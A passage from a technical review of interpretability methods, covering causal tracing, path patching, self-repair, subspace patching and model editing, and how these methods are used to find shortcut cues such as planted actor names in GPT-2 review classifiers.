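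The choice of counterfactual input also determines which information the experiment traces. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre traces information about the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian traces information about its language. In the film-review example, replacing the shortcut name with another name that also predicts "negative" would trace the actor's identity but might not change the classification. A neutral name is more useful for finding how the name affects the classification.

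The position of the change matters too. Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the three name movers when they replaced the second "John", but when they changed the two names in the opening clause, they found all three with almost every method they tried.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, notes that causal tracing is most informative when the inputs differ in a controlled way. Such inputs are not always available. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, uses the preferred and rejected answers in preference data as its two inputs. This saves researchers from writing new examples, but the answers may differ in length, content and style, so a head that mediates the difference in reward could be responding to any of these. The library also copies activations only up to the length of the shorter answer, and the same position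 in the two answers may contain unrelated words.

### Restoring or corrupting an activation

Researchers can copy activations in either direction. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why the results can differ, using an example in which two components, A and B, feed a third.

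| How the third component works | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupt A alone in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The behaviour breaks |
| It needs either A or B | The behaviour returns | No effect, because B still works |

In the invented review example, copying the head's neutral activation into the run with the shortcut name might lower the probability of "negative" only from 0.80 to 0.75. The head would then be sufficient for most of the name's effect but hardly necessary for it, probably because another component carries the same information. A researcher who tested only necessity might wrongly conclude that the head plays no part in the shortcut.

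Wang and colleagues found such redundancy in GPT-2. When they switched off the three main name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because "backup" heads compensated, some of which had contributed little before. Heimersheim and Nanda cite another study in which backup components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution, leaving a smaller but usually detectable effect.

Restoring a late activation can also recover the behaviour without revealing the earlier steps. Suppose an attention head moves information about the name to the end of a review, and a later MLP converts it into evidence for "negative". The MLP's clean activation already includes the head's contribution, so restoring it may recover the behaviour even while the head remains corrupted.

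Ablation is a simpler way to test necessity because it needs no matching input. Setting an activation to zero can disrupt the model, since later components may rely on its usual value. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they replaced activations with their averages over similar sentences. Averaging removes what varies between the sentences, such as names, and keeps what they share, such as grammar.

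### Probability or logit difference

To compare effects across examples, Zhang and Nanda use a normalised logit difference:

effect = (LD(restored) − LD(corrupted)) / (LD(clean) − LD(corrupted)).

The logit difference (LD) is the logit of the clean run's answer minus the logit of the corrupted run's answer. An effect of 0 means restoring the activation did not change LD, and 1 means it returned LD to its value in the clean run.

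Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over probability because probability can miss components that work against the answer. For example, two heads in the smallest GPT-2 reduce the logit of the correct name. After replacement, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, which was too little for them to detect, but they found both heads using the logit difference.

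The logit difference also excludes heads that raise the logits of all names equally, because these heads do not help the model choose "Mary" over "John".

The choice of metric can change where an effect seems to be. Using factual prompts with replaced subjects, Zhang and Nanda found that the total effect of MLPs at the subject's last token was 4.33 times their effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

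The choice matters less for a classifier with only two labels. On any one text, both measures then rank the components in the same order, as they do for plain gradients. The rankings can still differ after averaging over many texts, because probabilities change less when the classifier is already confident.

### Single layers or windows of layers

Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs in windows of ten layers because restoring the output of a single layer usually had a negligible effect. The 6.6-point MLP effect therefore comes from ten layers together. The 8.7-point effect at layer 15 comes from a single vector, but that vector accumulates the output of all the layers before it.

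Zhang and Nanda tested whether restoring a window of neighbouring MLP layers together has a larger effect than restoring each layer by itself and adding up the effects. The peak effect of restoring the layers together was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five, and 1.59 times for ten.

Several layers may need to work together to produce the answer, or restoring them together may block corrupted information from passing through the window. In both cases, the result applies to the whole window, so it can't be attributed to a single layer. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first. They tested only text generators with up to 6 billion parameters, and they only restored activations rather than corrupting them.

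Testing activations one at a time takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so restoring each hidden state separately for a ten-token prompt takes 480 runs, or 4,800 with ten samples of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest testing large parts of the network first, then smaller parts within those that matter. Researchers can also use faster approximations to choose which components to test.

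### Path patching

Changing a head's activation affects every later component that uses it, so ordinary causal tracing measures the head's influence through all routes combined. A head that affects the answer only through another head can have the same indirect effect as one that affects it directly. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, separates these routes.

The method tests whether one head, the sender, affects a chosen later component, the receiver, without going through other heads. It uses four runs:

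1. Run the model on the original input and save its activations.
2. Run it on a counterfactual input and save those activations too.
3. Run it on the original input again, giving the sender its counterfactual activation and holding every other head at its original value. Save the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run it on the original input once more, giving the receiver this saved input. Let everything after the receiver change normally, and measure the output.

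Researchers do not hold the MLPs fixed in the third run, so a "direct" route between two heads may pass through MLPs. They measure a head's direct effect on the answer by using the final running vector as the receiver.

Wang and colleagues used this method to work backwards from the answer in the task with John and Mary. GPT-2 gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of their sentences. For the counterfactual inputs, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name appeared twice. Only a few heads had a large direct effect on the answer. Three of them, the name movers, made the correct name more likely, and two made it less likely.

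They then looked for heads that affected the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine which positions a head attends to. They found four, which direct the name movers away from the repeated name. Working further back, they found heads that detect the repetition. The complete circuit, or group of components responsible for the behaviour, had 26 heads. Together, the heads find the names, exclude the one that appears twice, and output the other.

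The same approach could show how an actor's name affects a review's classification. If a head that reads the name affects the answer only through a later head, blocking the route between them should remove the first head's effect. Some of the effect should remain if the first head also affects the answer directly. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary causal tracing cannot distinguish the two cases.

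Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. They illustrate it with a two-layer network in which each layer adds its output to its input:

A(x) = f₀(x) + x

G(x) = f₁(A(x)) + A(x).

For example, if f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = 3z, an input of 1 gives A = 3 and an output of 12, which comes from four routes.

| Route from the input to the output | Contribution |
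|---|---|
| Through both layers | 6 |
| Through f₀ only | 2 |
| Through f₁ only | 3 |
| Through neither layer | 1 |

With a counterfactual input of 0, replacing the output of f₀ everywhere reduces the result by 8. Path patching can replace it on one route at a time. Replacing it only where it enters f₁ reduces the result by 6, and replacing it only where it goes straight to the output reduces the result by 2. In a real network, the layers are nonlinear, so the effects of the separate routes usually do not sum to the total effect.

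Researchers can use this approach to test whether an explanation is complete. They list the routes they consider important, give all the other routes the counterfactual input, and check how much the output changes. If the list is complete, the output should stay the same.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a standard explanation of how a small two-layer transformer continues repeated text, for example by predicting "athan" after "N" when "Nathan" appeared earlier. On their scale, 100% means the explanation reproduces the model's loss on every example, and 0% means it does no better than assuming the relevant attention heads have no effect. The initial explanation scored 28.2%. Adding routes they had overlooked raised the score to 48.6%, so even the standard explanation of a very small model missed much of what these heads do.

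Such scores are averages, so an explanation can score well while failing badly on a few inputs. This especially matters for shortcuts that affect only a small share of texts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using the largest error instead of the average when rare failures matter.

*The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, notes that path patching alone identifies only which heads are important. To learn what the name movers do, Wang and colleagues also examined which words these heads attended to and what they wrote to the output. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending only to a particular name, that name was among the five most likely outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

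## Tests of whether causal tracing finds the right components

Suppose that copying one attention head's activation from one run of a film-review classifier into another makes the answer more negative. This shows that the head can change the output, but not that it carries the influence of an actor's name on ordinary reviews, or that editing it is the best way to remove the shortcut. Researchers often conflate these three claims, but each needs its own evidence.

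### When one head is enough, and when both are needed

Heads can share the work of carrying a cue in ways that hide them from an experiment on one head at a time. Let a and b equal 1 when heads A and B carry the shortcut name, and 0 when they carry a neutral name. In each of three imaginary classifiers, the name can add up to 2 to the logit difference in favour of "negative":

either head suffices: 2 × max(a, b)

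both heads are needed: 2 × min(a, b)

the heads add up: a + b

The table gives the change in the logit difference after each intervention. Corrupting puts a head's neutral activation into the run with the shortcut name, and restoring does the reverse.

| Intervention | Either suffices | Both needed | Heads add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt A alone | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Corrupt A and B | −2 | −2 | −2 |
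| Restore A alone | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Restore A and B | +2 | +2 | +2 |

As in Heimersheim and Nanda's example, corrupting one head at a time misses redundant heads, and restoring one head at a time misses heads that are needed together. Using both methods finds the heads in all three classifiers.

That precaution fails when at least two of three heads must carry the name for it to have an effect. Corrupting one head changes nothing because the other two still carry the name, and restoring one changes nothing because one is not enough. Only experiments on several heads at once reveal that these heads matter. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, so testing every combination quickly becomes impractical.

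### Self-repair

In these examples, redundant heads carry the name all the time. Other backups, including some of those for GPT-2's name movers, contribute little until another component fails. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe this with a component x that normally equals the input u, and a later component f that adds to it:

y = x + f(x, u).

In self-repair, the later component's output f is 0 when x equals u, and u otherwise. If u = 2, the total output x + f is 2 + 0 before an ablation sets x to 0, and 0 + 2 afterwards. The total also stays the same if the later component erases the earlier one, with f = −x. It is then 2 − 2 before the ablation and 0 + 0 afterwards. In both cases x contributes 2 directly, but removing it doesn't change the total.

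McGrath and colleagues looked for such compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's original top answer. In one example, replacing attention layer 18's output made attention layer 20 contribute more. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

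Some of the compensation came from reduced suppression by late MLPs rather than from backup components. These MLPs normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lowered it less once an attention layer had stopped promoting it. When the researchers ablated attention layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from these MLPs. Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn self-repair from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but this model had trained without it.

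Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on a million tokens from its training data, and defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and replacing its activation removes that contribution but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

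Part of self-repair doesn't involve any other head or MLP. Before computing logits, the model divides its final vector by a measure of the vector's size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the division amplifies what is left. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, and removing a head that contributes 0.5 of it amplifies the rest by 2%. The logit becomes 1.02 × (15 − 0.5) = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of the expected 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair.

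A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component contributes nothing to the output on ordinary inputs, so researchers should also measure its direct effect in the intact model.

Direct effects can mislead in the opposite way. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the running vector when nothing is ablated. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. Information a layer writes about a name may therefore partly disappear one layer later.

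GPT-2 did not show this pattern. Researchers developed much of causal tracing on GPT-2, so their experience with that model may be a poor guide to how newer models respond to an intervention.

### Tracing several components at once

*Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) aims to find sets of components that have a large effect together. The researchers first replaced the activations of pairs of heads in the smallest GPT-2 and subtracted the two separate effects from the joint effect. The difference was positive for some pairs and negative for others. Vig and colleagues had found that head effects in GPT-2 were roughly additive overall, which can be true even when the effects within individual pairs are not additive.

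To search for larger sets, Yan and colleagues give each component a dial m between 0 and 1:

activation used = (1 − m) × current activation + m × counterfactual activation.

Gradient descent adjusts all the dials together to make the effect on the output as large as possible. A penalty on the sum of the dials keeps the set small, and a penalty on m(1 − m), where m is a dial's value, pushes each dial towards 0 or 1. The search removes components gradually, so it can in principle keep a pair whose members have no effect alone.

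They compared this joint search with two older strategies. Top-k selection ranks components by their individual effects and takes the highest. Greedy selection adds one component at a time, choosing whichever increases the effect most. The table shows the effect on gender bias when the attention weights of 10% of the heads are replaced. The effect is the proportional change in the ratio of the probability of an anti-stereotypical continuation to that of a stereotypical one, so 0 means no change. The random figure is the best result from 1,000 random sets of heads.

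| Model and dataset | Random | Top-k | Greedy | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, WinoBias | 0.080 | 0.108 | 0.111 | 0.109 |
| GPT-2 medium, WinoBias | 0.190 | 0.374 | 0.391 | 0.381 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, WinoBias | 0.064 | 0.089 | not run | 0.090 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WinoBias | 0.322 | 0.279 | not run | 0.752 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WinoGender | 0.326 | 0.450 | not run | 0.366 |

On most models, the heads with the strongest individual effects (top-k) were almost as good a set as any. The clearest exception was Llama-3.2-1B on WinoBias, where a random set had a larger effect than the top-k heads, and a joint search by gradient descent found a set with more than twice their effect. On WinoGender, top-k beat the joint search on the same model, so gradient descent had missed a better set. The main practical advantage of the joint search is speed. On GPT-2 medium with WinoGender, it took 1.6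 minutes, compared with 2.8 for top-k and 357 for greedy selection.

There may also be no single right list of components. When the researchers selected 20% of the heads in GPT-2 small, the heads chosen by top-k and by the joint search had nearly equal effects on WinoBias (0.111 and 0.115). Yet only 44% of the heads on either list were on both. A search for the largest effect finds components that can change the output together, and it may favour combinations of activations that never occur when the model reads ordinary text.

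### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also change the output through a route that the model does not normally use. This problem came to light in subspace patching, which copies only part of an activation. Networks often represent a concept as a direction in an activation rather than in a single unit, so researchers look for a direction v of length 1 and copy only the component along it:

patched activation = h + (p′ − p)v.

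Here h is the original activation, and p and p′ are the components along v in the original run and the other run.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x). The output is the sum of the units weighted by 0, 2 and 1, so it equals x. Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The table shows attempts to make the network treat an input of 1 as if it were 5.

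| Run | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, third unit copied from input 5 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 copied from input 5 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch produces the desired output while leaving the third unit unchanged. The first unit differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0 in normal use. Because the chosen direction combines these two units, the difference in the first moves the second away from 0.

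Researchers commonly find directions by searching for one that changes the output as intended, but this search can pick out a direction that works through a dormant route as easily as one the model normally uses. In the John and Mary task, for example, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one of GPT-2's MLP layers that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed very little. They also found a direction in the running vector that passed further checks of its role, so they do not reject subspace patching altogether.

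Their test for a misleading direction splits it into a part that the next weights map to zero and the remainder, then patches only the remainder. If most of the effect disappears, they treat the direction as illusory. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, applied this test to the third unit of the same small network, which everyone agrees is the real route. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights map to zero, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching only the second part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly labels the real route illusory.

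The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, so that direction would score better on the test. According to the reply, Makelov and colleagues' code also rescales the second part to length 1. On this network, the rescaled test gives 5 for both directions, so it cannot distinguish between them.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the directions found in MLP layers produced the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 answers correctly 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had instead relied on the change in logit difference, which can be large even when the answer stays the same. Wu and colleagues interpret the low figure as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as discoveries about how networks distribute information.

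The reply weakens both the proposed test and the main natural example, but the small network still shows that patching a direction can change the output even though the second unit is 0 for every input and so cannot carry information about the input in normal use. Researchers studying an actor's name can make a similar check by recording whether the parts of a direction that affect the output differ between ordinary reviews with and without the name.

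### Networks with known mechanisms

Three hand-set units are easy to check, but they bear little resemblance to a language model. InterpBench, a benchmark of networks with known circuits, allows the same kind of check on a larger scale. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested methods on 16 of its synthetic cases and a version of the John and Mary task. They scored each method by the structural Hamming distance, the number of changes needed to turn the recovered circuit into the true one. If the true circuit connects A to C and B to C, and a method reports A to C and A to B, it has missed B to C and wrongly added A to B, so the distance is 2.

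Yin and colleagues compared two fast gradient approximations to causal tracing with their own method, which predicts later activations from earlier ones by regression. The regression does not intervene on the network, but it recovered circuits about as accurately as the approximations.

This result is a reason not to assume that interventions always identify components better than correlations do. But the experiment did not measure the accuracy of exact causal tracing, and the synthetic networks may lack the backup components that large language models develop. Observational methods alone also cannot establish that changing a component would change the output.

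### Where to edit a model

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to decide where to edit facts in GPT models. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one weight matrix in an MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as "Rome" for the capital of Canada. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best in the layers where tracing shows the largest effect.

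In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers by restoring MLP outputs in windows of five layers. They then edited the fact at each of those layers and calculated the rewrite score, the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase. For example, raising the probability from 0.20 to 0.60 gives a score of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

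At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest tracing effect outside the layers researchers usually edit, but editing the usual layers still worked.

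ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict at any one layer. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

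The match was closest when the model was trained to give the right answer despite the noise that tracing adds to the subject. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that an edit in one can override information from others. Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, in which the edit activates a dormant pathway whether or not the layer stores the fact. Under either explanation, the result is strong evidence against using this kind of trace to choose an MLP layer to edit. The traced layers may still carry the fact in ordinary use, since an edit elsewhere could succeed even if they do. The result also does not directly test shortcuts, where the goal is to stop a model from using a cue rather than to change a fact.

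Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) questioned the traces in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* When they repeated Meng and colleagues' averages, they again found that MLPs mattered at an early site and attention at a late one. But they also found a weaker MLP effect at the late site, and the traces for many individual facts did not show this division. A researcher who relies on the average could therefore look in the wrong place for a particular name.

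For subject-verb agreement, the order was reversed, with attention effects strongest around layer 25 and MLP effects strongest in layers 30 to 35. This suggests that the pattern is not a general rule about how language models work, although different tasks may use different components. Niu and colleagues present this evidence as plots without a statistical measure of stability, so it is hard to judge how much their results disagree with those of Meng and colleagues.

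They also found that switching off a neuron can change the probabilities of words while leaving most of the model's answers the same. In BERT, they identified one neuron associated with "these" and "those". Switching it off lowered the probability of plural determiners before plural nouns, but accuracy in choosing between words such as "those" and "that" fell only from 100% to 94.8%.

A successful edit can also fail to carry over to closely related prompts. After ROME changed GPT-2 XL's completion of "To treat my toothache, I should see a" from "dentist" to "lawyer", the model still gave "dentist" for "tooth pain". On larger sets of facts, ROME made the requested change at least 96% of the time in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, but did much worse when the prompt used a synonym or reversed the relation. Similarly, an edit aimed at an actor's name could appear to work on the reviews used to design it,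 while the classifier still responds to the actor's nickname.

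## Causal tracing applied to shortcuts in language models

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) ran a real version of the actor's-name experiment. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews in which planted actors' names predicted the label, then traced how the names affected the model's answers.

### Planted actor names in GPT-2

The planted names appeared in 72 of the 24,862 training reviews, or 0.3%. (One passage in the paper gives 0.03%, which doesn't match those counts.) When a test review contained a name associated with the opposite label, accuracy fell by 33 percentage points on average.

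Overall accuracy would barely reveal this shortcut. Even if 0.3% of the test reviews contained a name that contradicted the label, a 33-point loss on those reviews would lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. In an i.i.d. test set, most of the names would agree with the label, so the shortcut might even raise accuracy.

How strongly a model associates a name with a sentiment label depends on the name's frequency and its purity, the share of its appearances that carry that label. Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common. A name that appears in 15 negative reviews and 5 positive ones multiplies the odds of "negative" by 3, while a name that appears in 19 negative and 1 positive multiplies them by 19. A more frequent name gives the model more training examples from which to learn the association.

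*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) reports experiments on other networks, which learned a planted pattern from one to three examples in training sets of at least 50,000. The paper counted a pattern as learned if it noticeably raised the probability of the associated class, which is an easier test to meet than a change of answer.

In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) varied purity, or how often birds appeared on their usual backgrounds, while keeping the training set the same size. An image network correctly classified 84% of waterbirds on land when background and label were unrelated. Its accuracy on these images fell to 74% when the background matched the label in 75% of training images, to 46% at 95%, and to 22% at 100%.

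### The route from the name to the label

Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching, which copies activations only along chosen paths, to trace how the names influenced GPT-2's answer. The main components were attention heads in late layers, especially head 2 of layer 11. These heads used information that MLPs in early layers had processed.

The early MLPs can convert the vector for an actor's name into evidence for a label, and the late attention heads then carry that evidence to the position where GPT-2 makes its prediction. Meng and colleagues proposed a similar split between MLPs and attention heads for recalling facts.

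Eshuijs and colleagues describe the result as a premature decision, in which the heads push the model towards a label before it has processed the whole review. GPT-2 computes all positions in a layer together, so "before" is best understood as referring to the available information. The vector at a name's position can draw only on the name and the words that precede it. If the reviewer names the actor in the opening sentence and praises the film afterwards, that vector cannot reflect the praise. Later words can still affect how strongly a head attends to the name's position.

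The traced circuit reproduced 57% of the names' effect for one class and 69% for the other, so the late heads are an important route but not the only one. The rest of the effect may pass through components outside the circuit or depend on combinations of components that the circuit omits.

### Head-based Token Attribution

Path patching needs pairs of reviews that differ in a suspected name. Eshuijs and colleagues used what they had learned about the heads to build Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), which scores the words of a single review.

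The score follows from the way an attention head works. At the last position of a review with n tokens, the head assigns each token j an attention weight aⱼ. Let vⱼ be the vector that the head would write if it gave all its attention to token j. Its actual output is the weighted sum

z = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ.

Let u be the classifier's weights for "negative" minus its weights for "positive". The head's direct contribution to the logit difference is the dot product u · z, which splits into one term per token:

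u · z = a₁(u · v₁) + a₂(u · v₂) + … + aₙ(u · vₙ).

A token's score is its own term, added up over the chosen heads:

HTAⱼ = Σₕ aⱼ,ₕ (u · vⱼ,ₕ).

The split is exact if the calculation holds the scaling from the model's final normalisation fixed. The scores then sum to the direct effect of the chosen heads, much as integrated gradients scores sum to a difference in output.

The following invented example shows why the attention weights alone would not be enough.

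| Token | Attention weight | Evidence for "negative" (u · v) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor's name | 0.30 | 5.0 | 1.50 |
| "terrible" | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| "the" | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The head attends most to "the" but gets almost no evidence from it. The name accounts for 1.50 of the total contribution of 1.76.

HTA separated the planted names from other words better than integrated gradients and LIME did, and it needs no baseline or altered copies of the review. But the comparison favours HTA because it examines heads that tracing has already linked to the shortcut, while the other two methods start without that information. To find an unknown cue with HTA, a developer would first have to know which heads to examine, and heads that respond to names may not respond to writing style or word overlap.

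HTA also measures only the direct effect of the chosen heads on the answer, so a head's score omits any influence the head has through later components. Because vⱼ comes from the running vector at position j, it can include information that earlier layers moved there from other words. A high score therefore identifies the position a head took its evidence from, which is not always the word where the evidence originated.

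### Switching off the heads

Eshuijs and colleagues then tried to repair the classifier by switching off the attention heads that process the names. With those heads off, contradictory names lowered accuracy by 6 points instead of 30.

The repair removed four fifths of the accuracy loss, even though the traced circuit reproduced only 57% and 69% of the names' effect. These figures are compatible because a shortcut changes an answer only when it outweighs the other evidence. Suppose a name adds 2 to the logit difference for "negative" and the rest of the review adds 1 for "positive", so the classifier answers "negative". Removing 60% of the name's effect leaves 0.8, which is less than 1, so the answer changes to "positive".

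The remaining 6 points may come from other routes or from components that compensate for the missing heads. The ablation also had side effects. A head that carries information about names can have other uses in the classifier, so developers who try this repair need to measure accuracy on both ordinary reviews and those with misleading names.

The ablation is the study's strongest evidence that these heads matter, because it measures the classifier's answers after an intervention. It does not show that GPT-2 lost its association between the names and the labels. The early MLPs still process the names, and further training could create another path from the names to the answer.

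### Neurons that respond to a cue

Le and colleagues looked for shortcuts in single neurons of image networks. For each neuron in the last layer before the classifier, they used GradCAM, a gradient-based method, to map the image regions that the neuron responds to, and kept only the strongest regions. The neuron's spurious score is the share of those regions that overlaps with the cue, averaged over images. If 80 of the 100 pixels kept for a neuron in one image lie on the cue, its score for that image is 0.8.

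This score is correlational because it measures where a neuron responds but not whether the classifier uses the response. To test whether it does, Le and colleagues switched off high-scoring neurons in a network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. Coloured patches appeared in nearly half of the benign training images and none of the malignant ones. The network recognised 57% of malignant lesions in ordinary test images but only 37% when the researchers inserted a patch.

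Switching off the neurons with scores above 0.7 raised the second figure from 37% to 40%. The small gain shows that those neurons contributed to the shortcut, but that most of it depended on other parts of the model. Two other repairs worked far better.

| Repair | Malignant lesions recognised despite a patch | Average spurious score of the neurons in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.40 |
| Switching off neurons that score above 0.7 | 40% | not reported |
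| Retraining the classification layer on balanced data | 71% | 0.39 |
| Learning which weights to remove throughout the network | 73% | 0.18 |

Retraining the last layer nearly doubled accuracy while leaving the average score almost unchanged. A network can therefore come to depend much less on a cue without losing the neurons that respond to it. How the classifier combines its neurons matters at least as much as what each neuron encodes.

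Le and colleagues also tried to repair the trained network by learning a mask that removed some of its connections. They learned the mask from training data that excluded benign images with patches. The masked network treated lesions with and without patches more alike. It recognised 45% of malignant lesions with a patch, up from 37%, but its accuracy on malignant lesions without one fell from 57% to 49%, evidently because some of the removed connections had helped it recognise cancer.

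In vision transformers, Le and colleagues found no comparable set of neurons devoted to the patch. Some attention heads responded to the patch and the lesion together. Language models are also transformers, so this is a reason to doubt that their shortcuts usually occupy a few dedicated neurons, though the evidence comes only from images.

### Information that a model encodes but may not use

Another way to look inside a model is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the input from the model's activations. If a probe can identify the actor in a review, that is only weak evidence of a shortcut, because the model may not use that information. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *ICON Decomposition* that methods based on this kind of test also flag concepts that merely correlate with the outcome or with one another.

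Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, tried to make probes more informative by comparing two of them. One probe predicts the label and the other predicts the shortcut feature. Each has a list of weights, w_label and w_cue, that defines a direction in the activations. Singh's entanglement measure is the absolute cosine similarity of the two directions:

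entanglement = |w_label · w_cue| / (‖w_label‖ ‖w_cue‖).

Singh hypothesizes that a cue does more harm when its direction is closer to the label's. Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are. It is 0 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 24/25, or 0.96, for (3, 4) and (4, 3).

The experiments used two small models, Llama 3.2 1B (2024) and Gemma 3 1B (2025). In one setting, negative film reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, "Speaker 1:" preceded positive reviews and "Speaker 2:" preceded negative ones. In a third, the shortcut was word overlap in MNLI. The table shows the results when 99% of the training examples followed the shortcut. The gap is accuracy on test data that follow the shortcut minus accuracy on data where the shortcut does not help. The entanglement ranges are approximate values from the deeper layers during training.

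| Shortcut | Model | Gap | Entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Llama | 51 points | 0.26–0.28 |
| Capital letters | Gemma | 39 points | 0.31–0.34 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 30 points | 0.09–0.15 |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 15 points | 0.08–0.14 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 15 points | 0.10–0.15 |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 14 points | 0.06–0.11 |

Capital letters produced both the highest entanglement and the largest gaps. The other results fit the hypothesis less well. On Llama, the speaker prefix and word overlap had about the same entanglement, but the prefix produced a gap twice as large. Singh nevertheless treats the prefix as a cue that the model encodes without much harm.

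The gaps also measure something different from the 33-point loss in the actor-name study. On film reviews, Singh tested the models on texts without the cue, while Eshuijs and colleagues tested theirs on texts where the cue contradicted the label. A model that can read opinions but prefers the cue might do well on Singh's test and badly on the one by Eshuijs and colleagues. This may be why Llama had a gap of only 14.4 points when 90% of the training reviews followed the capital-letter shortcut, whereas names in 0.3% of reviews caused a large loss in GPT-2.

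Singh also added a training penalty that discourages entanglement. It raised accuracy on data without a helpful cue by 10 points for capital letters and word overlap, but had almost no effect for the speaker prefix. These results need replication before anyone relies on them. The gain was exactly 10.0 points in all four successful cases, which is a surprising coincidence across two models and two tasks, and the plots offered as evidence from repeated runs are labeled "illustrative".

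The entanglement measure is correlational because it is computed without changing any activations. The penalty is an intervention, but it affects all of training, so an improvement would not establish that entanglement caused the original failures.

### Memorised benchmark answers

A model can also take a shortcut by memorising answers. If a benchmark's questions appear in the training data, a problem known as contamination, the model may recall an answer without working it out. In *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons (units inside an MLP) responsible for this recall in 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

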